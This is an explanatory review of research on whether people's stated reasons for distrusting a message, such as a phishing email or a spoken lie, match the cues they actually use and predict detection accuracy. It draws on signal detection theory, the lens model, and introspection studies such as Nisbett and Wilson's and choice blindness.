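# Do people's stated reasons for distrusting a message predict how well they detect deception?

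## Judgments, cues, stated reasons and accuracy

Deception detection is the task of distinguishing messages meant to mislead from honest ones. Psychologists have studied it for more than fifty years, mostly by recording students who lie or tell the truth on instruction and asking other people to judge the recordings. Computer security researchers study how people detect phishing emails, in which a criminal poses as a bank or an employer to get the recipient's password or money. More recent studies test whether readers can recognise text written by an AI system. Participants in these studies make a judgment, and researchers often also ask them for a reason.

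Most people can readily give a reason for distrusting a message, such as an odd sender address, clumsy English or a deadline that felt like a threat. That reason may accurately describe how they reached their judgment, or it may be a plausible story about a judgment they reached some other way. Security courses rely on something like the first being true when they teach staff to recite warning signs, and so do AI companies when they collect written reasons from the people they pay to rate a system's outputs.

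A cue is any feature of a message or its sender that might bear on whether the message is deceptive, such as a sender address that does not match the company in the signature. A named cue is one that a person says they relied on or believe in. A used cue is one that demonstrably shifts the person's judgments, whether or not they mention it. A valid cue is one that differs between deceptive and honest messages. A stated reason is any account a person gives of why they trusted or distrusted a message, and it may name several cues or none.

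Valid cues seldom settle whether a message is deceptive. *Nebulon Enterprise Simulated Threats for Phishing Research (NEST-Phish)* (2026), a collection of synthetic company emails, includes legitimate messages with phishing-like features. Real inboxes contain many such messages, since IT departments also set deadlines and ask people to click links.

### Three relations and two readers

Whether people's stated reasons predict how well they detect deception depends on three relations. The first is self-insight, or how closely the cues a person names match the cues they use. The second is how closely the cues they use match the valid cues, which depends on their habits and the messages they receive, and can be assessed without asking them. The third is whether people who name better cues are better at telling deceptive messages from honest ones.

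A made-up example keeps them apart. Take 50 phishing emails and 50 genuine ones, with two cues spread over them as follows.

| Cue | Phishing emails that have it | Genuine emails that have it |
|---|---|---|
| Sender mismatch | 40 of 50 | 5 of 50 |
| Spelling error | 15 of 50 | 10 of 50 |

Reader 1 flags every email with a sender mismatch and no others. This catches 40 phishing emails and clears 45 genuine ones, so Reader 1 scores 85%. When asked for a reason, Reader 1 says "spelling". This answer may be sincere. Perhaps a course stressed spelling, and Reader 1 checks the address so quickly and habitually that they don't notice doing it.

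Reader 2 flags every email with a spelling error and correctly gives spelling as the reason. With this rule, Reader 2 catches 15 phishing emails and clears 40 genuine ones, for an accuracy of 55%. Flipping a coin would give about 50%.

The two readers give the same reason, but their scores differ by 30 points because they rely on different cues. Reader 2 has perfect self-insight but relies on a nearly worthless cue, while Reader 1 relies on an excellent cue with no self-insight.

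The cues people name can correlate with their accuracy even when people have little insight into how they judge messages and the cues they use barely help. For example, a colleague who has just taken a security course might claim to check the sender's address but actually flag messages by their spelling, and score 55%. Another might claim to check the greeting but decide at random, and score about 50%. The first colleague names the better cue and scores higher, but without using that cue. An employer who saw this pattern across a workforce might well conclude, wrongly, that checking the sender's address had improved accuracy.

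The three relations are not fully independent. Nobody beats chance for long without using at least one valid cue, and all three relations hold when a person consistently uses a valid cue and names it correctly. But a study that measures only one relation does not show whether the other two hold.

The difference matters when someone uses the stated reasons to build a filter. An engineer who relies on Reader 1's explanation will block emails with spelling errors, and that filter scores 55%. An engineer who instead fits a statistical model to Reader 1's verdicts will find that they follow the sender address, and that filter can reach 85%. This works only if the model's inputs include the sender address, which would be missing if the engineer chose the inputs by asking Reader 1 what mattered. With Reader 2, the explanation and the verdicts both lead to the 55% filter.

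### How researchers collect reasons

"Spelling" could be an answer to several different questions, so what a researcher can learn from it depends a lot on how they ask.

Surveys ask about general beliefs rather than a particular message. Hartwig and Bond (2011), in *Why Do Lie-Catchers Fail?*, explain that most surveys give respondents a list of behaviours and ask how each relates to lying, while some let respondents name the behaviours themselves. They warn that the replies may reflect a conscious stereotype of liars that has little influence on actual decisions. Such surveys measure what people think they know about deceptive messages. A reader could be right about these messages but quite wrong about their own habits in judging them. *Insight and strategy in multiple-cue learning* (2006), a set of laboratory experiments on prediction from several cues, accordingly used separate measures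 for knowledge of the task and self-insight.

With a checklist, people judge a batch of messages and then tick the cues they used or give each cue a weight. Checklists are easy to score and put every respondent's answer in the same terms. However, people can tick a cue they never considered, and they cannot report one that is missing from the list. Their answers also depend more on memory as the batch gets longer.

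When participants give a free-text reason for each item, they write a sentence about the message they have just judged. Hartwig and Bond give the example "I thought the person was lying because she was stuttering". Because such a reason concerns one case, a researcher can check whether the cue was there. Researchers still have to sort the reasons into categories, which raises two difficulties. First, people can name the same cue but interpret it in opposite ways. In the free-text answers that *Engineered Persuasion* (2026) collected about phishing emails, one participant liked an email's "sense of urgency" as a professional touch, and another asked "Why must this be urgent?" A coder who recorded only "urgency" would treat these opposite reasons as the same. Second, many reasons name no cue. *An Analysis of the Impact of Psychological Factors and Techniques* (2026), a study of several kinds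 of social engineering, needed categories such as "Looks illegitimate" and "Scepticism / Distrust" for its participants' answers. "It looks illegitimate" repeats the verdict, so no one can check it against the message or use it as evidence for or against the person's self-insight.

Thinking aloud captures reasons even earlier, while the person is still reading and has no verdict to defend, so they are less likely to invent a neat explanation afterward. But it records what readers notice, and a reader can mention a logo without giving it any weight. Asking readers to highlight suspicious words ties each reason to an exact place in the text. Highlighting works badly for things that are missing, such as an account number, and it doesn't show whether a sentence troubled the reader because of its grammar or its content.

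In a commentary on research into unconscious influences, Sher and Winkielman (2014) adopt four standards for self-reports from the psychologists Newell and Shanks: a probe should be reliable, relevant to the behaviour in question, immediate and sensitive. They add that a researcher who hopes to show that people do not know their own minds benefits from a poor probe, since a vague or belated question will miss knowledge that people have.

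Measuring self-insight also requires establishing which cues a person used. The usual method is judgment analysis, also known as policy capturing, which Doherty, Stewart and Holzworth (2021) describe as a way to bring out the consistent policy beneath a person's inconsistent judgments. The researcher usually collects many verdicts from one person, records which cues each message contained, and runs a regression to estimate the weight of each cue. This method runs into trouble when cues are correlated. If every email with a sender mismatch also contained a spelling error, and no other email did, Reader 1 and Reader 2 would give identical verdicts and no regression could separate them. Researchers can avoid this problem by manipulating the cues so that they vary separately. Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025) did this for choices between homes and between films in *Introspective access to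 value-based multi-attribute choice processes*. Participants made 100 choices between options whose nine attributes the experimenters manipulated, then reported the weight they thought they had given each attribute. The same design would work for emails.

Even then, a mismatch between a reader's report and the regression does not prove the report wrong. In a commentary printed next to Sher and Winkielman's, Rakow asks why researchers treat the statistical model as the truth and the person's account as the error. Most such models assume that people add up a fixed set of cues with fixed weights. If someone checks the sender first and reads on only if the sender looks fine, their honest description will fit the model poorly because the model is wrong about how they decide. Morris and colleagues addressed this objection by fitting several decision rules to each participant's choices, including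 shortcuts that ignore most of the attributes, and by asking participants which shortcuts they had used.

### Which person, and which judgment

The question of whether better reasons go with better detection can apply to people or to individual verdicts. An employer choosing someone to screen suspicious mail needs to know whether people who give better reasons are more accurate. A supervisor checking a screener's verdicts needs to know whether the verdicts with better reasons are more likely to be correct.

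Stated reasons can predict which verdicts are correct without predicting which people are more accurate, and the reverse is also possible. Suppose two screeners each cite "sender" for half of their verdicts and "tone" for the other half, and each is right 90% of the time with "sender" and 60% of the time with "tone". Both score 75% overall, so their reasons don't help in choosing which screener to hire, but they help a great deal in choosing which verdicts to double-check. Readers 1 and 2 would present the opposite case if both reported honestly and with full insight. One would cite "sender" throughout and score 85%, and the other would cite "spelling" throughout and score 55%. Their reasons would then show which reader was more accurate, but not which of either reader's verdicts were correct.

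Research on confidence has faced the same choice of measure. DePaulo, Charlton and colleagues (1997), in *The Accuracy-Confidence Correlation in the Detection of Deception*, correlated judges' confidence with their accuracy, which bears on which person to choose. *Confidence Can Be Used to Discriminate Between Accurate and Inaccurate Lie Decisions* examines individual decisions instead. Volz, Reinhard and Müller (2022), in *The confidence-accuracy relation*, compared several such measures and attributed the discrepancies between them to conceptual differences. Researchers therefore have to pick the measure that fits their question, and this applies to studies of stated reasons too.

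Brennen and Magnussen (2022), in *The Science of Lie Detection by Verbal Cues*, point out that a method can distinguish a group of liars from a group of truth-tellers and still do very badly on a single statement. In the email example, spelling errors are 1.5 times as common in phishing as in genuine mail, but 10 of the 25 emails that contain one are genuine, so a spelling error is weak evidence that a particular email is phishing. A sender mismatch is stronger evidence, since only 5 of the 45 emails with one are genuine.

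### Accuracy and readiness to suspect

A percentage score also doesn't show whether a reader catches a lot of phishing by being good at spotting it or by distrusting nearly everything. Signal detection theory, a framework for measuring how well people pick out a signal from noise, separates the two by counting hits (deceptive messages the reader flags) and false alarms (honest messages the reader flags). Some tests use a scale instead of a yes or no. *Phishing vulnerability compounded by older age* describes one in which participants rate 40 emails from "definitely safe" to "definitely suspicious", and either of the two suspicious ratings counts as a hit when the email is phishing.

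Wright, Berry and Bird (2013), in *Deceptively simple*, set out the two measures for lie detection. The measure of ability is

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate)

and the measure of bias is

c = −0.5 × [z(hit rate) + z(false alarm rate)].

Here z converts a proportion into a distance from the middle of a normal curve, in standard deviations, so that 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes roughly 1 and 16% roughly −1. A d′ of zero means no ability to tell the two kinds of message apart. A positive c means that the reader leans towards trust, and a negative c that the reader leans towards suspicion. (Wright and colleagues give the signs of c the other way round in their text, but their formula yields the reading given here, which *The Connection Between Deception Detection and Financial Exploitation* also uses.)

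The table adds two readers to the earlier pair.

| Reader | Hits | False alarms | Correct | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reader 1 | 40 of 50 | 5 of 50 | 85% | 2.12 | 0.22 |
| Reader 2 | 15 of 50 | 10 of 50 | 55% | 0.32 | 0.68 |
| Trusting reader | 15 of 50 | 5 of 50 | 60% | 0.76 | 0.90 |
| Suspicious reader | 45 of 50 | 35 of 50 | 60% | 0.76 | −0.90 |

The trusting and the suspicious reader are equally good at telling phishing emails from genuine ones. In a study that showed only phishing emails, however, the suspicious reader would score 90% and the trusting reader 30%. With 10 phishing emails and 90 genuine ones, which is more like an ordinary inbox, the trusting reader would score 84% and the suspicious reader 36%. Someone who never flagged anything would score 90% on that same mix.

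Suspicious people probably give more reasons for distrusting a message, so a study of stated reasons needs to count false alarms as well as hits. A reader who lists six warning signs for every email may catch more phishing than one who lists none, but may also distrust more legitimate emails. Counting both shows whether the reader who lists more signs is better at telling phishing from legitimate email.

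Truth bias is the tendency to judge messages honest more often than the evidence warrants. It makes people look better at recognising truths than lies, a gap called the veracity effect. *Increasing skepticism toward potential liars* notes that this gap follows arithmetically from the bias. The trusting reader above correctly judges 90% of the genuine emails but only 30% of the phishing emails because they flag so few. Street (2016) argues, however, that leaning towards belief can be a smart guess when the available cues carry little information. If nine emails in ten are genuine and the one on the screen has no telling feature, "genuine" is the best guess. The same habit will look like gullibility in a laboratory test with equal numbers of genuine and phishing emails.

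### The lens model

The lens model relates cues, judgments and accuracy in one equation. The psychologist Egon Brunswik developed it to study visual perception, from an analogy by his colleague Fritz Heider, and Kenneth Hammond applied it to clinical psychologists' judgments in 1955. As Kaufmann, Adelman and colleagues (2025) explain in *Brunswik's Lens Model*, a person cannot observe the thing they want to judge, such as tomorrow's weather or a stranger's honesty, and has to infer it from cues, which stand between the person and the object like a lens. A cue's validity is its correlation with the truth, and its use is its correlation with the person's judgments.

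Hartwig and Bond apply the model to lie detection. They measure accuracy as the correlation between actual deception and judgments of deception, and not as a percentage. A researcher first runs a regression that predicts from the cues which messages are deceptive, then a second regression that predicts from the same cues which messages the person will judge deceptive. Accuracy is then the product of three numbers:

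accuracy = predictability of deception from cues × predictability of judgments from cues × matching.

Predictability of deception is the correlation between the first regression's predictions and the truth. It is a property of the messages, so it is low for every reader when deceptive and honest messages barely differ. Predictability of judgments is the correlation between the second regression's predictions and the person's verdicts. It is high when the person judges similar messages consistently. Matching is the correlation between the two sets of predictions. It is high when the person gives the cues roughly the relative weights that best predict deception.

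To fit the two readers into this, suppose their cues occur together in 12 of the phishing emails and 1 of the genuine ones. A third person, the erratic reader, judges emails by the sender address, as Reader 1 does, but reverses the verdict at random on one email in five.

| Reader | Predictability of deception | Predictability of judgments | Matching | Accuracy (correlation) | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
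| Reader 1 | 0.706 | 1.000 | 0.997 | 0.70 | 85% |
| Reader 2 | 0.706 | 1.000 | 0.164 | 0.12 | 55% |
| Erratic reader | 0.706 | 0.598 | 0.997 | 0.42 | 71% |

All three readers see the same emails, so the first number is the same for all three. Reader 2 fails on matching and would gain from learning a better cue, but the erratic reader already has the right cue and would gain nothing from that lesson. If the erratic reader says "I go by the sender's address", the reason is sound and close to true, yet this reader scores 14 points below Reader 1, who names the wrong cue.

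With enough verdicts, an engineer can nevertheless build as accurate a model from the erratic reader as from Reader 1. *Determinants of linear judgment* (Karelaia and Hogarth, 2007) describes replacing a judge with a model of that judge, known in this field as bootstrapping. The model applies the judge's policy without lapses, so its accuracy is the predictability of deception multiplied by matching. For the erratic reader, this is 0.70, the same as for Reader 1.

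The simple product rests on an assumption: the errors of the two regressions must be uncorrelated. Karelaia and Hogarth give the full equation, which adds a term for the case where they are not:

r = G × Rₑ × Rₛ + C × √[(1 − Rₑ²)(1 − Rₛ²)]

Here r is accuracy, G is matching, Rₑ and Rₛ are the predictability of deception and of judgments, and C is the correlation between the two sets of errors (unrelated to the bias measure c). When C is zero, the second term is zero. C can differ from zero when the researcher has left out a cue, or when people combine cues in ways a weighted sum does not capture. For example, if some readers notice that a request is out of character for the colleague who supposedly sent it, and nobody coded for that, their verdicts will be right more often than the coded cues can explain, and the product alone will understate their accuracy.

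Neither equation includes the reasons people give for their judgments, so a researcher can compute every term without asking for them. Hartwig and Bond, who estimated that poor lie detection is due mainly to weak cues, treated the accuracy of these self-reports as an open empirical question. To measure self-insight, researchers have to separately ask participants which cues they used and compare the answers with the weights from the second regression.

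## Whether people can report what moved their judgment

Psychologists have argued for nearly fifty years about how far to trust people's accounts of what influenced them. The best-known argument against trusting these accounts is Nisbett and Wilson's *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977). Nisbett and Wilson observed that people often overlook things that influenced a choice, and that the explanations people give closely match the guesses of outsiders who never faced that choice. They inferred that people explain a choice by applying a theory, widely shared in their culture, about what usually causes such choices, rather than by looking back at how they made it.

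### Influences that people overlook

The most famous evidence for the first observation comes from Nisbett and Wilson, who posed as consumer researchers and asked 52 passers-by which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. People picked the rightmost pair almost four times as often as the leftmost. Nobody gave position as a reason, and when the interviewer asked whether position could have affected their choice, almost everyone denied it.

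In another experiment, 81 students memorised pairs of words, such as "ocean" and "moon", and later had to name a detergent. Learning a relevant pair doubled the chance that a student would give the word it hinted at (here, "Tide"), from 10% to 20% on average. The students still remembered nearly all the pairs but almost never cited them as reasons for their answers, instead saying things like "My mother uses Tide".

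People also made the opposite mistake. Some students watched a documentary while a power saw ran in the hall outside. The noise had no detectable effect on their ratings of the film, but 55% of them said it had lowered at least one rating.

Nisbett and Wilson chose these situations because they expected people to misreport what influenced them, so the results don't show how often people do this in daily life. They acknowledged this and added that their own predictions about what would influence people were no better than the participants' reports.

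### Explanations that match outsiders' guesses

Nisbett and Nancy Bellows compared people's reports with outsiders' guesses. They gave women a long file on an applicant for a job at a crisis centre and varied five facts: whether the applicant was attractive, had superb academic credentials, had spilled coffee over the interviewer's desk or had been in a serious car accident, and whether the reader expected to meet her. Readers rated the applicant on four qualities and said how each fact had affected each rating. The researchers worked out each fact's real effect by comparing the ratings of readers who got it with those of readers who didn't. A separate group, who never saw a file, guessed how each fact would affect their ratings.

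| Quality rated | Correlation of readers' reports with outsiders' guesses | Correlation of readers' reports with real effects |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | 0.99 | 0.94 |
| Liking | 0.89 | −0.31 |
| Sympathy | 0.84 | 0.14 |
| Flexibility | 0.77 | 0.11 |

The readers' reports agreed with the outsiders' guesses whether or not the reports were accurate. Both groups were wrong about three of the qualities but right about intelligence, presumably because everyone knows that good grades make a person seem clever. Nisbett and Wilson therefore proposed a stricter standard, under which a report counts as evidence of awareness only if it is more accurate than an outsider's guess.

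These correlations are limited evidence about individuals because each one compares group averages for just five facts. The researchers also calculated the real effects by comparing groups, so they could not establish which facts had moved any one reader. The experiment is good evidence that people share theories about causes, but a reader could share those theories and still know something about her own judgment that an outsider doesn't.

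### Whether the researchers asked the right question at the right time

Ericsson and Simon (1980), in *Verbal Reports as Data*, replied that Nisbett and Wilson's conclusion depended on how the researchers had questioned participants. In their model, people can report only what they have paid attention to. While a thought is still in short-term memory, they can say it aloud. Later they have to retrieve it from long-term memory, and they may fill gaps by inference. Highly practised steps become automatic and bypass short-term memory, so people cannot report them even immediately afterwards.

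Ericsson and Simon found that many of the studies in Nisbett and Wilson's review asked for information that people had never held in memory. One experimenter, for instance, asked participants why they had accepted more electric shock than average. A participant who had never compared themselves with anyone else could only speculate. Other studies asked how people would have reacted if the experiment had been different, or waited long enough for participants to forget the relevant thoughts.

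Reports that people make while doing a task are much more accurate. Ericsson and Simon describe an experiment in which participants sorted cards and stated a rule on every trial. They put the card where they had said they would on all but 11 of 34,408 trials. This is an easy case because the participants were consciously looking for a rule, but the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that people never know what guides their decisions.

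The two sides also agree about some of what people can report. Nisbett and Wilson accept that people know what they are attending to, feeling and planning, and Ericsson and Simon point out that their own model counts these things as reportable. On either view, a person reading an email can report noticing an odd sender address. It is harder to establish whether that person can also report how much the address contributed to their verdict.

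Newell and Shanks (2014) later argued, in *Unconscious influences on decision making*, that position was probably never part of anyone's decision about the stockings. Shoppers usually look at such items from left to right. If they prefer each new pair as long as it is no worse than the one before, they will end up choosing the rightmost of four identical pairs. Someone who follows this rule is correct to say that they judged quality and did not care about position. Newell and Shanks compare this to a woman who views flats from Monday to Thursday and takes the last one, since nobody would say that the day of the week had unconsciously influenced her.

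This is a good defence of the shoppers' self-knowledge, but it doesn't make their reasons more useful to anyone else. Because all four pairs were equally good, a shopkeeper could not predict the next customer's choice from hearing "quality", but could predict it from the positions of the pairs that earlier customers chose. Position was therefore a used cue, even if no shopper thought about it. Similarly, a person who has just caught one phishing email might read the next more critically, find an awkward phrase and truthfully give it as the reason for distrusting the message. The earlier email would have influenced the verdict without appearing in the explanation.

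Newell and Shanks conclude from their wider review that there is little convincing evidence of unconscious influences on decisions. Sher and Winkielman accept that poor measures of awareness have weakened the evidence for such influences, but think Newell and Shanks understate how much of it remains.

### Swapped faces

Nisbett and Wilson's experiments could show that a group's explanations were wrong, but rarely that a particular person's explanation was wrong. Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, found a way to show this for individuals. They showed each of 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. On some trials, the experimenter then handed over the chosen photograph and asked for the reasons. On three trials, the experimenter used a card trick to hand over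 the rejected one instead.

Participants noticed only 13% of the 354 swaps at the time, and no more than 26% even when those they mentioned in a final interview are included. People were no better at noticing when the two faces looked less alike. In most cases they went on to explain why they had preferred a face they had turned down. The researchers named this effect choice blindness. Hall, Johansson and colleagues (2006), in *How something can be said about Telling More Than We Can Know*, present it as a continuation of Nisbett and Wilson's work, which they say had been cited constantly but had not led to a programme of experiments.

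Some of the explanations cannot have been true, because they cited features that only the swapped-in face had. A participant who chose a blonde woman, for example, cannot have done so because of her dark hair. Other participants gave reasons that fitted only the original face, for instance by praising a smile when the woman in the photograph they were now holding looked solemn. They had kept some memory of their real choice, even though they hadn't noticed the swap.

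Three raters who didn't know which trials involved a swap found no difference in emotion, detail or certainty between the explanations for swapped and unswapped choices. The explanations were also about equally long. This suggests that a confident, detailed explanation may be no more accurate than a vague one.

Johansson and colleagues considered the more radical possibility that people also invented their explanations for unswapped choices. The similarity between these explanations and those for swapped choices doesn't establish this, since true and false accounts can easily sound alike. Many participants may also have forgotten which face they picked and, when a stranger asked what they liked about their supposed choice, simply described the face in front of them. People can forget a choice even if they knew their reasons when they made it. Johansson and colleagues draw no conclusion about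 the mechanism. Politeness is a less likely explanation. Johansson told the BPS Research Digest that the later interviews had ruled out participants being afraid to mention the swap.

People can also make the reverse error. Vogel, Hall and colleagues (2024) report in *The right face at the wrong place* that people who reached the outcome they wanted through an incorrect action rejected that outcome with very high confidence. People sometimes seem to check what they did instead of what they got. Researchers have since tried similar swaps on people who compare AI systems' answers for a living.

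### Comparing stated weights with used weights

Choice blindness experiments can show that a stated reason is false, but they don't measure how much people know about their own judgments in general. To measure this, researchers compare the weights from judgment analysis with the weights a person states, often by dividing 100 points among the cues. The correlation between the two sets is the measure of self-insight.

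Here is a made-up example with one reader, four cues and two reports that the reader might give.

| Cue | Weight estimated from verdicts | Points in report A | Points in report B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sender mismatch | 0.70 | 40 | 30 |
| Spelling error | 0.10 | 30 | 40 |
| Urgent tone | 0.10 | 20 | 20 |
| Generic greeting | 0.00 | 10 | 10 |
| Correlation with estimated weights | | 0.85 | 0.36 |

Report A gets a high score although it greatly overstates the role of spelling. Report B differs only in swapping the top two cues, but scores less than half as high. With so few cues, a single mistake about the main one can make a person with partial insight appear to have almost none.

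People's stated reliance on cues has often matched their actual reliance poorly. Newell and Shanks cite a 1972 study of 13 professional stockbrokers in which the correlation between the two was only 0.34. Judges in such studies tend to overstate their reliance on minor cues and understate their reliance on major ones, as in report A.

Some of this gap may come from the method. Researchers estimate the weights from a person's verdicts on every case, sometimes hundreds, but ask for the stated weights only once, at the end. When asked which cues they used, people may also answer a different question, such as which cues matter in the world. Researchers create another problem when they remove the natural correlations between cues. Newell and Shanks give the example of a doctor who treats excess weight and high blood pressure as interchangeable signs because they usually occur together. If an experimenter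 invents patients who have one without the other, the doctor may rely sometimes on one sign and sometimes on the other. The regression will then give each a moderate weight, while the doctor rates both as very important. In such a case, the regression may be misleading and the doctor's report sound, as Rakow warned in *Self-insight research as (double) model recovery* (2014).

People seem to report what moved their judgment more accurately when they are asked better questions. In *Insight and strategy in multiple-cue learning*, participants rated how much they relied on each cue every time they made a prediction. Newell and Shanks report that these ratings correlated strongly with the weights estimated from the predictions, and that giving the ratings did not change how accurate the predictions were. They also describe a study that used structured interviews to draw out the judgment policies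 of 19 flight instructors. For 12 of the instructors, the policy from the interview predicted their judgments better than the regression weights did.

People may also recognise their own weights better than they can state them. In *The assessment of self-insight in judgment policies*, Reilly and Doherty (1992) showed people an array of policies, each described by its cue weights, and asked them to find their own. According to Newell and Shanks, participants showed far more insight on this test than the usual correlations had suggested, although their own correlations were still poor to moderate.

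*Measuring Doctors' Self-insight into their Treatment Decisions* extended the test to 32 British family doctors, who had made prescribing decisions about 130 hypothetical patients. Ten months later, each doctor saw 12 bar charts of cue weights, including their own, and picked the three that seemed closest to how they prescribed. A doctor who guessed would include their own chart 25% of the time. The doctors included it 48% of the time when the charts showed weights estimated from doctors' decisions, and 50% of the time when the charts showed the weights doctors had stated. After so long, they are unlikely to have recognized their charts by remembering particular numbers.

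People probably know more about their own judgments than they manage to express in words or numerical weights. But this knowledge doesn't help someone who has only their stated reasons. In Reilly and Doherty's studies, the weights estimated from a person's verdicts in almost every case predicted that person's new verdicts better than the weights the person stated.

### Homes, films and paid observers

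The strongest evidence that people can report their own weights comes from Morris and colleagues, who ran five studies with 1,144 participants. In three of the studies, people made the 100 choices described earlier, between homes or films, using a table of each option's nine attributes. The researchers told participants at the start to pay attention to how they were choosing, but not that they would have to report it. Participants who chose between films had to watch the trailer for one of their picks, so that their choices had a real consequence.

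The researchers then worked out how each person had chosen. In the simplest model, the value of option A is a weighted sum of its attributes:

V(A) = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + w₉a₉

Each a is the option's score on one attribute, such as size or kitchen quality, and each w is the weight that the person gives that attribute. The chance of choosing A over B depends on the difference in value:

P(A) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β[V(A) − V(B)]))

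When β is large, the person nearly always picks the option with the higher value. When it is zero, they choose at random.

The researchers also allowed for three shortcuts. People might decide based on a single attribute, give equal weight to every attribute they consider, or note which option is better on an attribute but not by how much. Combinations of these gave six possible methods, including the full weighted sum. For each participant, the researchers calculated how probable each method was, with a penalty for more flexible models, and averaged the weights from all six, counting the more probable methods more heavily. When they tested this procedure on simulated choosers with known weights, it recovered those weights almost perfectly. Only 40% of the real participants used the full weighted sum, which earlier studies had assumed everyone used.

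Morris and colleagues recruited observers for the other two studies to test whether participants were merely inferring their weights from their own choices. Each observer watched all 100 choices of one earlier participant, then reported that person's weights. Unlike the participants, the observers earned a bonus for accuracy.

| Who reported the weights | Choices | Number of people | Average correlation with estimated weights |
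|---|---|---|---|
| Choosers | Homes, same set for everyone | 237 | 0.80 |
| Choosers | Homes, new set for each person | 251 | 0.86 |
| Choosers | Films | 235 | 0.57 |
| Observers | Homes, same set for everyone | 212 | about 0.63 |
| Observers | Films | 209 | about 0.32 |

Some of the high scores were easy to get, because about half of the people choosing homes relied on a single attribute and only had to name it. But excluding everyone who relied on a single attribute, the averages in the three studies of choosers were still 0.75, 0.82 and 0.52. People were worse at describing their overall method. Between 35% and 47% correctly identified which shortcuts they had and hadn't used, compared with 17% by chance.

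The choosers' advantage over the observers meets the standard Nisbett and Wilson set. The test was also harder, because these observers saw every choice, while Nisbett and Bellows's outsiders had only a brief description of each fact. The choosers may still have known their own tastes from past experience, without needing to introspect. Morris and colleagues looked for signs of this, but choosers with more experience of renting homes or picking films were no more accurate, and observers of a similar age and background to the chooser did no better than others. The researchers think introspection is the likelier explanation but do not claim to have proved it.

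They also asked 147 decision scientists to predict the average correlation for homes. Their mean prediction was 0.44, and only three guessed as high as 0.80. The experts were apparently more pessimistic about introspection than these results support.

People varied widely around the averages, from perfect accuracy to worse than chance. Nothing the researchers measured explained much of this variation, including questionnaires about how well people thought they understood themselves. An employer therefore can't identify people with good self-insight by asking them whether they have it.

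Morris and colleagues asked only about the nine attributes in the table, not about influences such as whether an option appeared on the left. Their findings are therefore compatible with Nisbett and Wilson's, because people can accurately report how much weight they give the things they know they are considering and still overlook effects of position, order or mood.

*What You Bring to the Table* (Farber, 2026), an undergraduate thesis on food choice, found much weaker evidence that people can report what drove their choices. Farber had 471 people make 27 choices between foods that varied on nine attributes, and then rank the attributes. Only 12.9% ranked first the attribute that had apparently mattered most in their choices, when guessing would give about 11%. This result deserves much less weight than Morris and colleagues' finding, both because it comes from an undergraduate thesis and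 because 27 choices are few for estimating nine weights. Morris and colleagues used 100 choices because their simulations showed they needed a large number. Farber also could not classify 53.8% of participants as using any systematic strategy, and people without a stable strategy may have no top attribute to report. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that correlations of 0.80 will carry over to every kind of everyday choice.

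### From attribute tables to messages

People report most accurately how much weight they gave each attribute when they have a few clearly labelled attributes to consider, have just made their choices and use a consistent rule. Judging a message meets these conditions only in part. The cues in an email, such as a sender mismatch or spelling errors, are not labelled, so the reader has to find them and may react to some without naming them. Morris and colleagues suggest that people may be less aware of attributes that are presented less explicitly.

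Nisbett and Wilson listed several kinds of influence that people should be especially bad at reporting, and many of them apply to messages. They include the absence of something expected, such as a customer's name or account number, and the context in which a message arrives. Spoken lies add posture and tone of voice, which people have few words to describe. Practice could make influences even harder to report. If Ericsson and Simon are right, a security analyst who has checked thousands of sender addresses may no longer notice doing so.

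Training makes reports harder to interpret. Nisbett and Wilson observed that stockbrokers and clinical psychologists could describe with some accuracy how they weighted different cues, but thought these professionals might be repeating rules they had been taught. People who have taken a phishing course could be doing the same. Nisbett and Wilson suggested a control that would work well for email, which is to ask people what weights a colleague would use. If those answers predict a person's verdicts as well as the person's own report does, the report adds nothing beyond common knowledge.

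Morris and colleagues also studied a different kind of judgment. A preference only requires people to know what they like, while whether an email is genuine is a question of fact. The prediction experiments in *Insight and strategy in multiple-cue learning* are closer to judging an email, and people in them were good at reporting how much weight they gave each cue, but those experiments also gave people a short list of cues.

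Some reasons for distrusting a message should still be reliable. Suppose an email claims to come from a bank but has a stranger's personal address, and the reader stops at that address and immediately writes down that it looks wrong. Nisbett and Wilson's theory and Ericsson and Simon's would both predict that this report is accurate. They would also predict a much less accurate report from a reader who deletes fifty emails at a glance and explains the decisions at the end of the day.

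## The signs of lying people name and the signs that sway them

When researchers ask people how they can tell that someone is lying, the most common answer is that liars look away. The Global Deception Research Team, in *A World of Lies* (2006), asked 20 men and 20 women in each of 58 countries and sorted more than 11,000 answers into 103 beliefs. According to *Unraveling the Misconception About Deception and Nervous Behavior*, 64% of respondents mentioned averted gaze, and it was the most common answer in 51 of the countries. Nervousness came next at 28%, followed by incoherent speech and body movements at 25% each.

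Police officers often name averted gaze too. In a British study, 73% of 99 officers said they used it as a cue. *Strong, but Wrong* (Bogaard, Meijer and colleagues, 2016) found that 23% of 95 officers in the Netherlands named it, compared with 52% of 104 students. But 27% of the Dutch officers mentioned behaviour without specifying it, and some of them may have meant gaze.

Averted gaze is the sign of lying that people around the world name most often, but it is nearly worthless for detecting lies. In 2003 the psychologist Bella DePaulo and colleagues reviewed 120 studies of 158 possible cues and found that most had little or no relation to deception. Liars gave fewer details, told slightly less plausible stories and spoke at a higher pitch, but they did not reliably differ from truth-tellers in how much they fidgeted or blushed. Averted gaze could still influence people's judgments about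 who is lying.

### Which cues go with suspicion

Hartwig and Bond wanted to know why people get only about 54% of verdicts right in lie detection experiments, when guessing would get 50%. People might be relying on the wrong cues, or the valid cues might be too weak to help much. They ran four meta-analyses, which are statistical summaries of many studies. The first covered 4,638 speakers in 153 groups and the 18,837 people who judged them. For each of 66 cues, Hartwig and Bond estimated how strongly it correlated with judges' suspicion. They compared these correlations with the cues' correlations with actual lying, which they calculated from DePaulo's data.

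| Cue | Correlation with judges' suspicion | Correlation with actual lying |
|---|---|---|
| Seeming competent | −0.59 | −0.02 |
| Seeming ambivalent | 0.49 | 0.19 |
| Plausible story | −0.47 | −0.11 |
| Uncertain voice | 0.43 | 0.14 |
| Number of details | −0.37 | −0.20 |
| Seeming nervous | 0.30 | 0.12 |
| Averted gaze | 0.28 | 0.05 |
| Eye contact | −0.15 | 0.00 |
| Fidgeting | 0.03 | 0.04 |

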